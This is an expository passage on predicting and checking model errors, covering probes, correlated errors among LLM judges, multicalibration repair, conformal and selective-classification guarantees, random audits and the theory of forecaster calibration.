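Other experiments also found unused information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 74% of the trials in which a language model had chosen the wrong one from about 50 candidates. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks and found that the visual evidence for the right answer was readable in intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until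 the last layers. Unused information of this kind explains how a probe can beat a model's output probabilities without any information from outside the model.

### Do trained networks merge different inputs?

Exactly shared feature vectors, as in the example, almost never occur in a language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely give different prompts different hidden states at the last token.

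The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible because some weights separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. The theorem doesn't cover models that use rounded numbers to save memory, since rounding can make two states identical.

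The final hidden state of an ordinary language model identifies the whole prompt. If the model always picks the most probable next token, the prompt also determines the answer and whether it is right. So a perfect error predictor that reads only that hidden state exists in principle. But it might have to work out the right answer itself, in which case it would do equally well with only the prompt.

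What a practical probe can do depends on how far apart the hidden states for right and wrong answers lie. If a linear probe's scores are Gaussian with equal variance in both groups, and the group averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\big(d/\sqrt2\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=0.01$, no two inputs need have the same features, but the AUROC is only 0.503. This is the computational case in the last row of the table. For a small predictor, inputs that it can't separate are as good as merged.

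*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes neural collapse in image classifiers. Late in training, after the training error has stopped falling, the network maps images of the same class to similar or even identical features. If the collapse were complete, an error predictor on the last layer would get no information beyond the predicted class and could output only one error rate per class. But the finding concerns training images, and features usually vary more on new ones, so collapse limits such predictors without making them useless.

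A network with an unconstrained feature extractor can also map inputs from outside the training distribution to the same features as ordinary inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) studied a method that assigns high confidence to inputs whose features resemble those of the training data. When the two kinds of input share the same features, the method is confident about both.

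*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) gives a way to find such cases by comparing two representations. It searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. The two pictures in such a pair are visibly different. If CLIP were right about one and wrong about the other, ViLU and FailSAE, which predict CLIP's errors from its own features, would have little information for telling the two cases apart. A predictor that used DINOv2's features could distinguish the pictures easily. The search shows that such pairs exist but not how often they cause errors.

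### Wrong answers that resemble recall

Language models have a comparable blind spot for facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. That association may lead the model to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which is right, and also to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong.

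To find such errors, Cheang and colleagues stopped each model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its output changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. They then trained several detectors to separate right answers from each type of error. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs.

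| What the detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Some of this contrast follows from how they sorted the errors. Unassociated errors depend less on the subject's name than the average right answer does, so any detector of that dependence has an advantage in catching them. But the sorting doesn't explain the low figures for associated errors. The best probe also detected associated errors better than the answer's probability did, so the hidden states kept some of the distinction between those errors and right answers.

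Errors of this kind matter most for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, 52% of answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Suppose a probe rejected every unassociated error but could not tell associated errors from right answers. It would assign every remaining answer an error probability of $14/66$, or 21%, and at $c=0.25$ it would accept them all. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, because retrieved documents can distinguish a birthplace from a place of study even if the model's features hardly do.

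### When the training data left out a class

A blind spot can also come from the training data. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) consider a classifier that meets a label it never saw in training. Suppose customers begin to fill empty boxes on the bank's cheques with asterisks, but the reader can return only the ten numerals. Let $u(x)$ be the true probability that scan $x$ is an asterisk. Even a reader that learned the training posterior perfectly would report

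$$q_y(x)=\frac{\eta_y(x)}{1-u(x)},$$

because it divides all the probability among the numerals. The table shows two scans.

| Scan | Probability of an asterisk | True posterior of the likeliest numeral | Reported posterior | Chow's rule at 0.75 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Abstain | Answer |
| An asterisk slightly like a 7 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | Answer | Abstain |

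If the bank only wants to reject asterisks, so that misreading a numeral carries no penalty, the plug-in rule makes the wrong decision on both scans. No other threshold gets both right, since one below 0.50 accepts both scans and one above 0.90 rejects both. If misreading a numeral also carried a penalty of 1, abstaining on the ambiguous digit would be correct, but accepting the asterisk would still be a mistake.

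The lemma of Narasimhan and colleagues states the general result. If the best rule rejects whenever $u(x)$ exceeds some $t$, this is equivalent to rejecting when

$$\max_y q_y(x)>\frac{\max_y\eta_y(x)}{1-t}.$$

They describe this as the opposite of Chow's rule, since it rejects when the reported posterior is high. This description is easy to misread because the threshold on the right-hand side varies by input. With $t=0.5$, a clear 7 whose reported and true posteriors are both 0.99 has a threshold of 1.98, so the rule accepts it. The rule rejects an input when the reported posterior is much higher than the true one.

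They also derived the best rule when both kinds of mistake matter. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of a wrong label on a familiar input. The classifier should abstain when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\big(1-\max_y q_y(x)\big)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

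The ratio compares how common the scan is among unfamiliar inputs with how common it is among familiar ones, and the reader's probabilities for the ten numerals contain no information about it. If the old cheques had no asterisks, an error predictor trained on the reader's past mistakes won't learn the ratio either, even if its input includes the entire scan. The bank needs examples of the new symbol, or a separate measure of how unusual a scan is.

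### Predictors that read another model

If a model's own features have blind spots, features from another model might reveal them. *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), compares the two sources by using probes to predict whether a target model will answer a question correctly. One probe reads the target's hidden state at the end of the question, and others read the hidden states of different models given the same question. The main targets are Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and a further test adds the larger Qwen-3-32B.

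On three sets of factual questions, the outside probes did about as well as the target model's own probe. In the version with all four models, the own probe's AUROC minus the best outside probe's ranged from −0.014 to +0.021, and only Gemma's own probe had a clear lead. On mathematics problems, the models' own probes had no advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference between the probes. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detected the outside model's chances of success would usually predict the target's too. They therefore tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, the target's own probe now led in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.034. On MATH,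 the larger mathematics set, it was still slightly behind for all four targets.

The lead on factual questions appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through each network and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think this lead reflects each model's own memory, since models can memorise different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem.

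The restricted test exaggerates the difference, however. In training, the outside probe learns that signs of success in the outside model usually mean success for the target, but on the test questions they always mean failure. Even so, the own probe was hardly useful on those questions. The reported figures imply that for Gemma on the TriviaQA test questions, its AUROC was about 0.53 and the outside probe's was 0.50, compared with 0.75 and 0.73 on all questions.

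Both kinds of probe probably got much of their signal from the question's topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's hidden states kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance on the factual sets. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that a model's own features contain special information, and no evidence that another model's features reveal many additional errors. The researchers compared the two sets of features but did not combine them in one probe, which would have been the most direct test of whether another model's features add anything.

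Language models trained as error predictors gave a similar result. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When the predictor saw only the question, neither model predicted its own success better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But accuracy is a poor measure of self-knowledge in this test, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and always predicting success would have done equally well.

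When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Qwen is also the stronger of the two on MMLU, with an accuracy of 83.5%, and a predictor that can work out the right answer can check whether the other model gave it. In terms of the table of losses, the stronger model adds information that the weaker one lacks. If a bank can afford to run the stronger model on every input, it also gets a predictor that makes better use of the input.

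Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the successes and failures of eight models. It beat predictors trained on a single model's record by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. Its AUROC was 0.867 when predicting Qwen3-8B's own answers, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on that model's record. The shared predictor was trained on about eight times as many labelled answers as each single-model predictor, which may explain part of the gain. But the records of other models were still useful training data. Phi-3-mini was not among the eight, and the shared predictor reached 0.876 on its answers, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

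The predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. It needed only a one-dimensional correction, and recalibrating with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

Access to a model's internals also does not always help another capable model predict its behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Adding descriptions of the model's internal activations from three tools did not improve Claude's predictions over the transcript alone. This task differs from predicting errors, and the tools' descriptions rarely included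 the cause of the behaviour.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

An outside model helps only where it does not share the first model's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and, where they had the data, architecture.

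Such agreement affects any model that judges another's answers. If the judge would have made the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Adding models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

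Some measures of shared error also count chance outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. A forecasting error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so three forecasters who all stated the true probability would have identical errors, and a correlation of 1, without having made any mistake. The figure therefore can't show how much of the correlation comes from common faults. Mislabelled questions also add apparent shared errors to tests of accuracy, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

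In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured errors among models that judged which of two responses was better. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average error rate varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their correlation was 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how difficult the open-weight judges found each item left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged on this benchmark, so generally difficult items don't seem to explain it.

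A different design does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were still correlated. Disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels may explain some of this correlation.

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. This is a reason to use the weaker model as the checker, but its accuracy matters too. Suppose the bank uses a model with an 8% error rate, close to that of the three leading judges, and sends an item to the clerk whenever a second model disagrees. With $c=0.25$, the averages from the experiment imply the following.

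| Second model | Error rate | Correlation | Share of the first model's errors it flags | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Cost if the clerk gets every flagged item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 0.080 |
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 40% | 50% | 0.064 |
| Open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 55% | 13% | 0.123 |
| Independent leading model (hypothetical) | 8% | 0 | 92% | 50% | 0.043 |

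The open-weight model flags more of the errors, but it also flags a third of the correct answers. Since only 13% of the answers it flags are wrong, the bank is better off ignoring its flags. The other leading model misses 60% of the errors and still saves money, though less than half as much as an equally accurate model with independent errors would. These figures use only whether each model agrees with an answer. A graded score from the open-weight model might pick out a smaller group of answers with an error rate above 25%, which would be worth sending to the clerk.

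## Whether the regress of checkers can be escaped

In the last example, a checker from another company missed 60% of the first model's errors. The bank could add a third model to catch some of those, but the third model would also make mistakes. This suggests an argument that no system of checkers can ever be trusted:

1. The model makes errors, so it needs a checker.
2. The checker also learned from data, so it makes errors too.
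3. Anything that makes errors needs a checker.
4. So every checker needs another one, without end.

### What another checker could add

The first premise is only partly right. Even a model that reports the true posterior makes errors, but by Chow's rule it needs a checker only if the checker has information the model lacks.

The second premise is true of almost any learned checker, but "error" has two meanings here. If an error predictor gives a smudged digit a 30% chance of being misread and the digit reader gets it right, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. It is wrong only if the share of misread digits among such scans differs from 30%.

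The third premise is false. Suppose the bank stacks ten checkers, each of which reads the scan and the outputs of the checkers below it. The final decision still depends only on the scan, so Chow's bound applies to the whole stack. When the reader was overconfident about smudged digits, its average loss was 0.0075 above the bound, so ten checkers together can reduce the loss by at most 0.0075 per digit. If the first reduces it by 0.006, the other nine can reduce it by at most 0.0015 in total. The bank should stop adding checkers once the next one would cost more than it could save.

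The bank doesn't know the true posterior, so it can't compute these savings in advance and needs a stopping rule based on things it can measure. It also has to accept a weaker guarantee than the argument requires. It can end the regress by establishing that, say, at most 2% of accepted digits are wrong, but it still won't know which ones. Where the scan itself is ambiguous, no amount of checking the scan will show whether the digit is wrong.

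### Building each correction into the model

An error predictor that beats the self-estimate reveals a multicalibration failure, so the bank can correct the reported posterior and look for another failure in the corrected version. It isn't obvious that this process ever ends, because raising the confidence on digits in blue ink may make it too high for hurried digits, if many of those are also in blue ink.

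The regress does end. As in the argument about large networks, repairing a multicalibration violation of size $b$ lowers the squared error by at least $b^2$, which Gollakota and colleagues also prove. The squared error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the bank can make at most $1/b^2$ such repairs, or 400 for $b=0.05$.

The number of repairs is usually much smaller, since repairs can remove only calibration loss and grouping loss. On the batch of careful and hurried digits, these losses total 0.0225, which allows at most nine repairs of size 0.05. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) proves a similar limit for a related algorithm, where the maximum number of rounds is proportional to the initial squared distance from the true probabilities.

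A posterior may still be wrong after the available tests detect nothing more to correct. If the bank's only test function is the program that recognises each kind of handwriting four times in five, one repair removes only 0.0081 of the batch's 0.0225, and the program then detects no further error.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues gave the original repair algorithm in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A simple version starts with a probability of 0.5 for every input and searches a collection of groups for one whose average prediction is off by more than $\alpha$. It shifts every prediction in that group by the same amount to correct the average, then searches again. If the group contains a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, the repair lowers the squared error by at least $\alpha^2\gamma$, so repairing small groups can take many rounds. With $\alpha=0.05$ and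 groups that each contain at least a tenth of the inputs, the algorithm needs at most 1,000 rounds if the group averages are exact.

In practice the bank has to estimate those averages from labelled digits. The full algorithm checks calibration within each group at each predicted value, so every repair changes the sets of digits the next search examines. If the bank uses the same labels in every round, it may start repairing chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by using fresh labels or by adding noise with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any one example can affect the result.

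The search also takes a lot of computation. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a class does clearly better. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must grow at least as a power of the number of groups. A practical search may therefore stop while violations remain.

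They describe the corrected predictor as only slightly larger than the circuits that define the groups, but their bound on its size grows as $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$, which is already 1.6 million in the example above.

Repair also can't remove every error, however good the search. The digits that the reader misreads always form a badly miscalibrated group. On the batch, the reader's confidence in them is 0.8 and its accuracy is zero. But the bank can't identify this group until it has the labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that somebody could identify from the input.

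### Setting the threshold on fresh labels

The bank can measure how well the reader and checker work together instead of improving the checker. It collects new labelled digits, applies the threshold, and counts the errors among the digits it accepts. This last step doesn't need another learned model.

If $k$ of $n$ accepted digits are wrong, the bank can compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving

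$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true rate were $b$. Suppose the bank fixes its threshold in advance and then finds 16 errors among 800 accepted digits. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 3.0%. This procedure gives a bound below the true error rate at most one time in twenty.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a way of choosing the threshold. The engineer specifies a target error rate, and the algorithm does a binary search for the lowest threshold whose bound is below the target, computing the bound at each step with $\delta$ divided by the number of steps. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, though a poor checker reduces the bank's coverage or leaves it unable to reach the target. On the batch where every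 confidence is 0.8, for example, no threshold brings the error rate below 20%, and the bound would almost certainly show that.

On CIFAR-10, the thresholds were set with about 5,000 labelled images and tested on another 5,000. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

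The bounds they report look too low, though. For the 1% target, the model misclassified about 31 of 3,900 accepted images in the first sample. At their confidence level of 99.9%, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the 0.99% they report. Their proof also treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses the same labels to choose it. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds, instead of the number of steps, would fix this and raise the bound to about 1.8%.

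Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for sets of answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for predicting a number, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The engineer fits a model on half of the data and measures the size of its errors on the other half. With 99 held-out patients, the interval for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest error. The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, even if the model is bad.

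For digits, the same method returns a set of numerals, and the bank could accept a digit whenever the set contains just one. But the 95% applies to all digits, not to the accepted ones. If 60% of the sets contain a single numeral and every miss occurs among them, the error rate on accepted digits is 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%.

### Why no method can certify every input

Both guarantees hold only on average. The reader misread 7.9% of the batch in which one digit in ten had a continental upstroke. A bank with a target of 8% could accept the whole batch and meet its target, even though the reader misread 70% of the digits with the upstroke. Barber and colleagues give a medical example in which intervals with 95% coverage are never right for patients under 25. This can happen if those patients are 4% of the total and the intervals are right for 99% of everyone else.

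A guarantee for each input would be better, but Barber and colleagues restate a theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman that rules this out unless one makes assumptions about the distribution. If a method's intervals have 95% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, then their expected length is infinite at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Detailed scans are like this, because no two are quite the same. However many digits the bank has labelled, the reader might still fail on some small cluster of scans that the sample missed.

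The theorem concerns intervals for an outcome, but an error predictor estimates a correctness probability, which is the average outcome at a given input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists three papers that prove similar impossibility results for such averages.

A weaker demand is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. An engineer can meet it by using intervals with 99.5% coverage overall, since even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. These intervals are much wider, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can make them substantially narrower if the guarantee has to cover every group of that size.

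One way around this is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes, which allows coverage at each input to approach the target as the data grow. The other is to guarantee coverage only for a limited class of groups, such as patients who resemble the one being treated. The intervals can be narrower if the class is simple, but as with repair, the guarantee depends on which groups the designer chose.

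### Abstaining where plausible models disagree

A system can also abstain without a separate checker, by answering only when all the models that fit its data agree. Suppose the bank knows that a 1 and a 7 differ only in whether the top stroke is longer than some fixed length, but not what that length is. In its labelled digits, the longest stroke on a 1 is 3.0 mm and the shortest on a 7 is 3.4 mm. Any cut-off between those lengths fits the data. If the reader abstains on strokes between those lengths and answers on all others, it will never make a mistake, because the true cut-off is one of those that fit.

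In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener recall their earlier proof that this works for more general classes of rules. If the class is finite, for example, the share of rejected inputs shrinks as the training set grows. The regress stops because accepted answers need no checking, but only if the labels contain no noise and the true rule belongs to the class. The method can't verify either assumption. If some customers write 1s with long strokes, the digit reader will accept them as 7s.

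Their newer method allows for noise. It finds the rule with the fewest training errors, keeps every rule that does almost as well, and answers only where all of these rules agree. With high probability, the best rule in the class is among them, so whenever the method answers, it gives the same answer as the best rule.

That may not be good enough. In the earlier example of dark and faint digits, the best linear rule separates 1s from 7s by shape, but each faint digit is equally likely to be labeled 1 or 7. With enough data, all the linear rules that do almost as well agree on nearly every faint digit, so the system answers those digits and gets half of them wrong. Disagreement between rules measures uncertainty about which rule is best, not the uncertainty about the label that Chow's rule uses.

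The guarantee also takes a lot of data. "Almost as well" means within

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(d\ln(2em/d)+\ln(8/\delta)\big)}{m}}$$

of the lowest training error, where $m$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For lines in two dimensions, $d=3$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the system must keep every line whose training error is within 33 percentage points of the best. Even if the other constants in the theorem all equal 1, it guarantees a coverage of only 34%. A million examples raise this to 92%.

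Finding the best rule is often computationally infeasible too, so El-Yaniv and Wiener tested an approximation. They retrain a support vector machine so that it gives an input the opposite label, then measure how much the training error rises. If it barely rises, the data provide little evidence about that input's label, and the system should abstain. They ranked inputs by this increase on six medical datasets, with 100 training examples each, and compared the results with the usual ranking by distance from the decision boundary. The new ranking did better on five datasets and about equally well on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the error rate never fell below 8% with the usual ranking, but fell to zero with the new one as coverage shrank. However, the guarantee doesn't extend to the approximation, which also requires retraining the classifier 11 times for every input.

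### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The guarantees so far assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A fraudster who finds one misread digit that the bank accepts can use it on every cheque. Any fixed error predictor that judges each input separately has the same problem, because inputs it misjudges, even if rare in the labelled data, can make up most of the new ones.

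*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method called Rejectron for handling arbitrary test inputs. Rejectron trains a classifier as usual and then takes a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It searches for a second classifier in the same class that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

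If accepted inputs contained many errors, the true rule would itself be such a second classifier, because it agrees with the training labels and disagrees with every error. The search would then continue. With $n$ labelled training inputs and $n$ unlabelled test inputs, the theorem sets

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system accepts and gets wrong at most a fraction $2\epsilon$ of future test inputs, and rejects at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs from the training distribution. With $d=3$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million examples of each kind, these limits are 3.7% and 1.9%. With 10,000 of each, they are 32% and 16%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the dependence on $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable, whereas in ordinary learning without noise the error falls roughly as $d/n$.

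The theorem requires that the true rule belong to a known class, that the unlabelled batch be available before the system decides what to reject, and that the labels not change. The merger with a continental bank would break the last condition. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of $\eta$, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections will both be below a constant times $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is much larger than $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small.

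The theorem also sets no fixed limit on the share of test inputs the system rejects. If the test inputs look nothing like the training data, the system may reject them all.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. An attacker found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and made 3,000 variations of each, with barely visible differences. These variations formed half of the test set. The abstaining network SelectiveNet rejected 24% of the test set and misclassified 77% of the rest. The researchers then trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and rejected those that were clearly from the test set. This simplified version of their method achieved a low error rate on accepted images while rejecting few ordinary letters. It worked because thousands of nearly identical images stand out in a batch, even if each one looks normal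 alone.

### Random audits

The bank's clerk normally sees only the digits that the system rejects. If the bank retrains its error predictor on the clerk's labels, the predictor gets better on digits it already flags but learns nothing about the errors it accepts, so a blind spot can last indefinitely.

The bank can avoid this by sending the clerk a random sample of accepted digits. A sample chosen by the checker would leave out the same blind spots. If a blind spot holds a share $s$ of accepted digits, the chance that an audit of $n$ digits includes none of them is $(1-s)^n$. The table shows this chance for 1,000 digits, along with the chance of seeing none of the blind spot's errors if the reader misreads 70% of the digits in it.

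| Share of accepted digits in the blind spot | Chance that the audit includes none of them | Chance that it includes none of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 61% | 70% |

An audit will therefore probably find at least one error from a blind spot of 0.5%, but may well find none from a blind spot of 0.1%. Somebody must also notice that the few misread digits from the blind spot share an upstroke. At 0.5%, the bank would expect three or four of these, mixed with about 20 other errors if the reader misreads 2% of ordinary digits.

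Auditing 1,000 digits at 0.25 each costs as much as 250 misreadings. If the bank learns to recognise the upstroke, sending each digit that has it to the clerk saves 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 of a misreading. If the blind spot covers 0.5% of accepted digits, the audit pays for itself after about 110,000 accepted digits. A large bank would process that many quickly, but a small system with a rare blind spot may never recover the cost of finding it.

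Audits also supply the random labelled examples needed for repair and for setting thresholds, and repeated audits can reveal that the distribution has changed. The auditor need not be perfect, but the auditor's errors limit what the bank can measure. If the clerk misreads 1% of digits, even a perfect reader will appear to misread about 1%. The bank can check the clerk against evidence that doesn't come from rereading the scan, such as customer complaints about misdirected payments.

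Some organisations can't audit at all. Goldwasser and colleagues mention messaging platforms, where privacy rules may prevent anyone from labelling private messages.

### Can a forecaster detect its own miscalibration?

Audits use labels from outside the system. A model that used its own probabilities to judge their accuracy would run into a problem that statisticians studied in the 1980s. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts follow by the laws of probability from a single prior, which is an initial distribution over possible histories.

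In 1982 Dawid proved that a forecaster must be certain that the share of rainy days will approach the average forecast over any endless series of days chosen using only what the forecaster knew in advance. One such series is all days with a forecast near 30%. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each day's outcome differs from the forecast by zero on average, whatever happened before, so the differences average out over many days.

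A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, whatever the record shows. If it has rained on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%, the forecaster can't simply change the next 30% to 20%, because they already took that record into account when they arrived at 30%. A classifier's self-estimate has the same limitation, since it is calculated as if the reported posterior were true.

The result depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that coherent forecasters who don't learn the outcomes expect to be calibrated only under further conditions. The same applies to a reader that gets labels only for the digits it rejects, because it doesn't learn whether it read the accepted digits correctly.

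Dawid doubted that any prior could guarantee calibration in fact as well as in expectation, but left the possibility open. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that no such prior exists. For any prior, there is a possible world where the chance of rain depends on the forecast in a way that makes every forecast wrong. When the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than forecast, so it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%. When the forecast is above 50%, rain is less likely than forecast.

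The philosopher Belot considers a much weaker requirement, that forecasts be right on average over the days when they are at least 50% and, separately, over the days when they are lower. Forecasts fail even this test if it rains exactly when they are below 50%.

So no checker can be calibrated in every possible world. But Oakes's example requires outcomes that respond to each forecast. A spammer who adapts to a filter comes close to meeting that condition, whereas the true value of a handwritten digit doesn't depend on the bank's software.

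A forecaster can be calibrated even against such an opponent if it chooses its forecasts partly at random, so that the opponent has to act before seeing the exact forecast. Gopalan and Hu cite a 1998 result of Foster and Vohra, in which the total calibration error of such a forecaster over $T$ days grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average error per day shrinks towards zero. The forecasts can still be uninformative, like giving the yearly average chance of rain every day.

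Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that any two sequences of forecasts that pass a stricter test must eventually agree. The test requires forecasts to be calibrated on every series of days that a computable rule can select. The probabilities they agree on depend on the information the forecasters use, as the true posterior does in Chow's rule.

*The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event, and defines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. By that definition, every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This removes the paradox but doesn't help the bank, which needs to know how often its reader is wrong.

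In a comment published with the 1982 paper, Joseph Kadane objected that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite one. A complete prior would also specify in advance how the forecaster would respond to every possible record, so a surprising record would give no reason to abandon it. Kadane added that nobody could write down such a prior.

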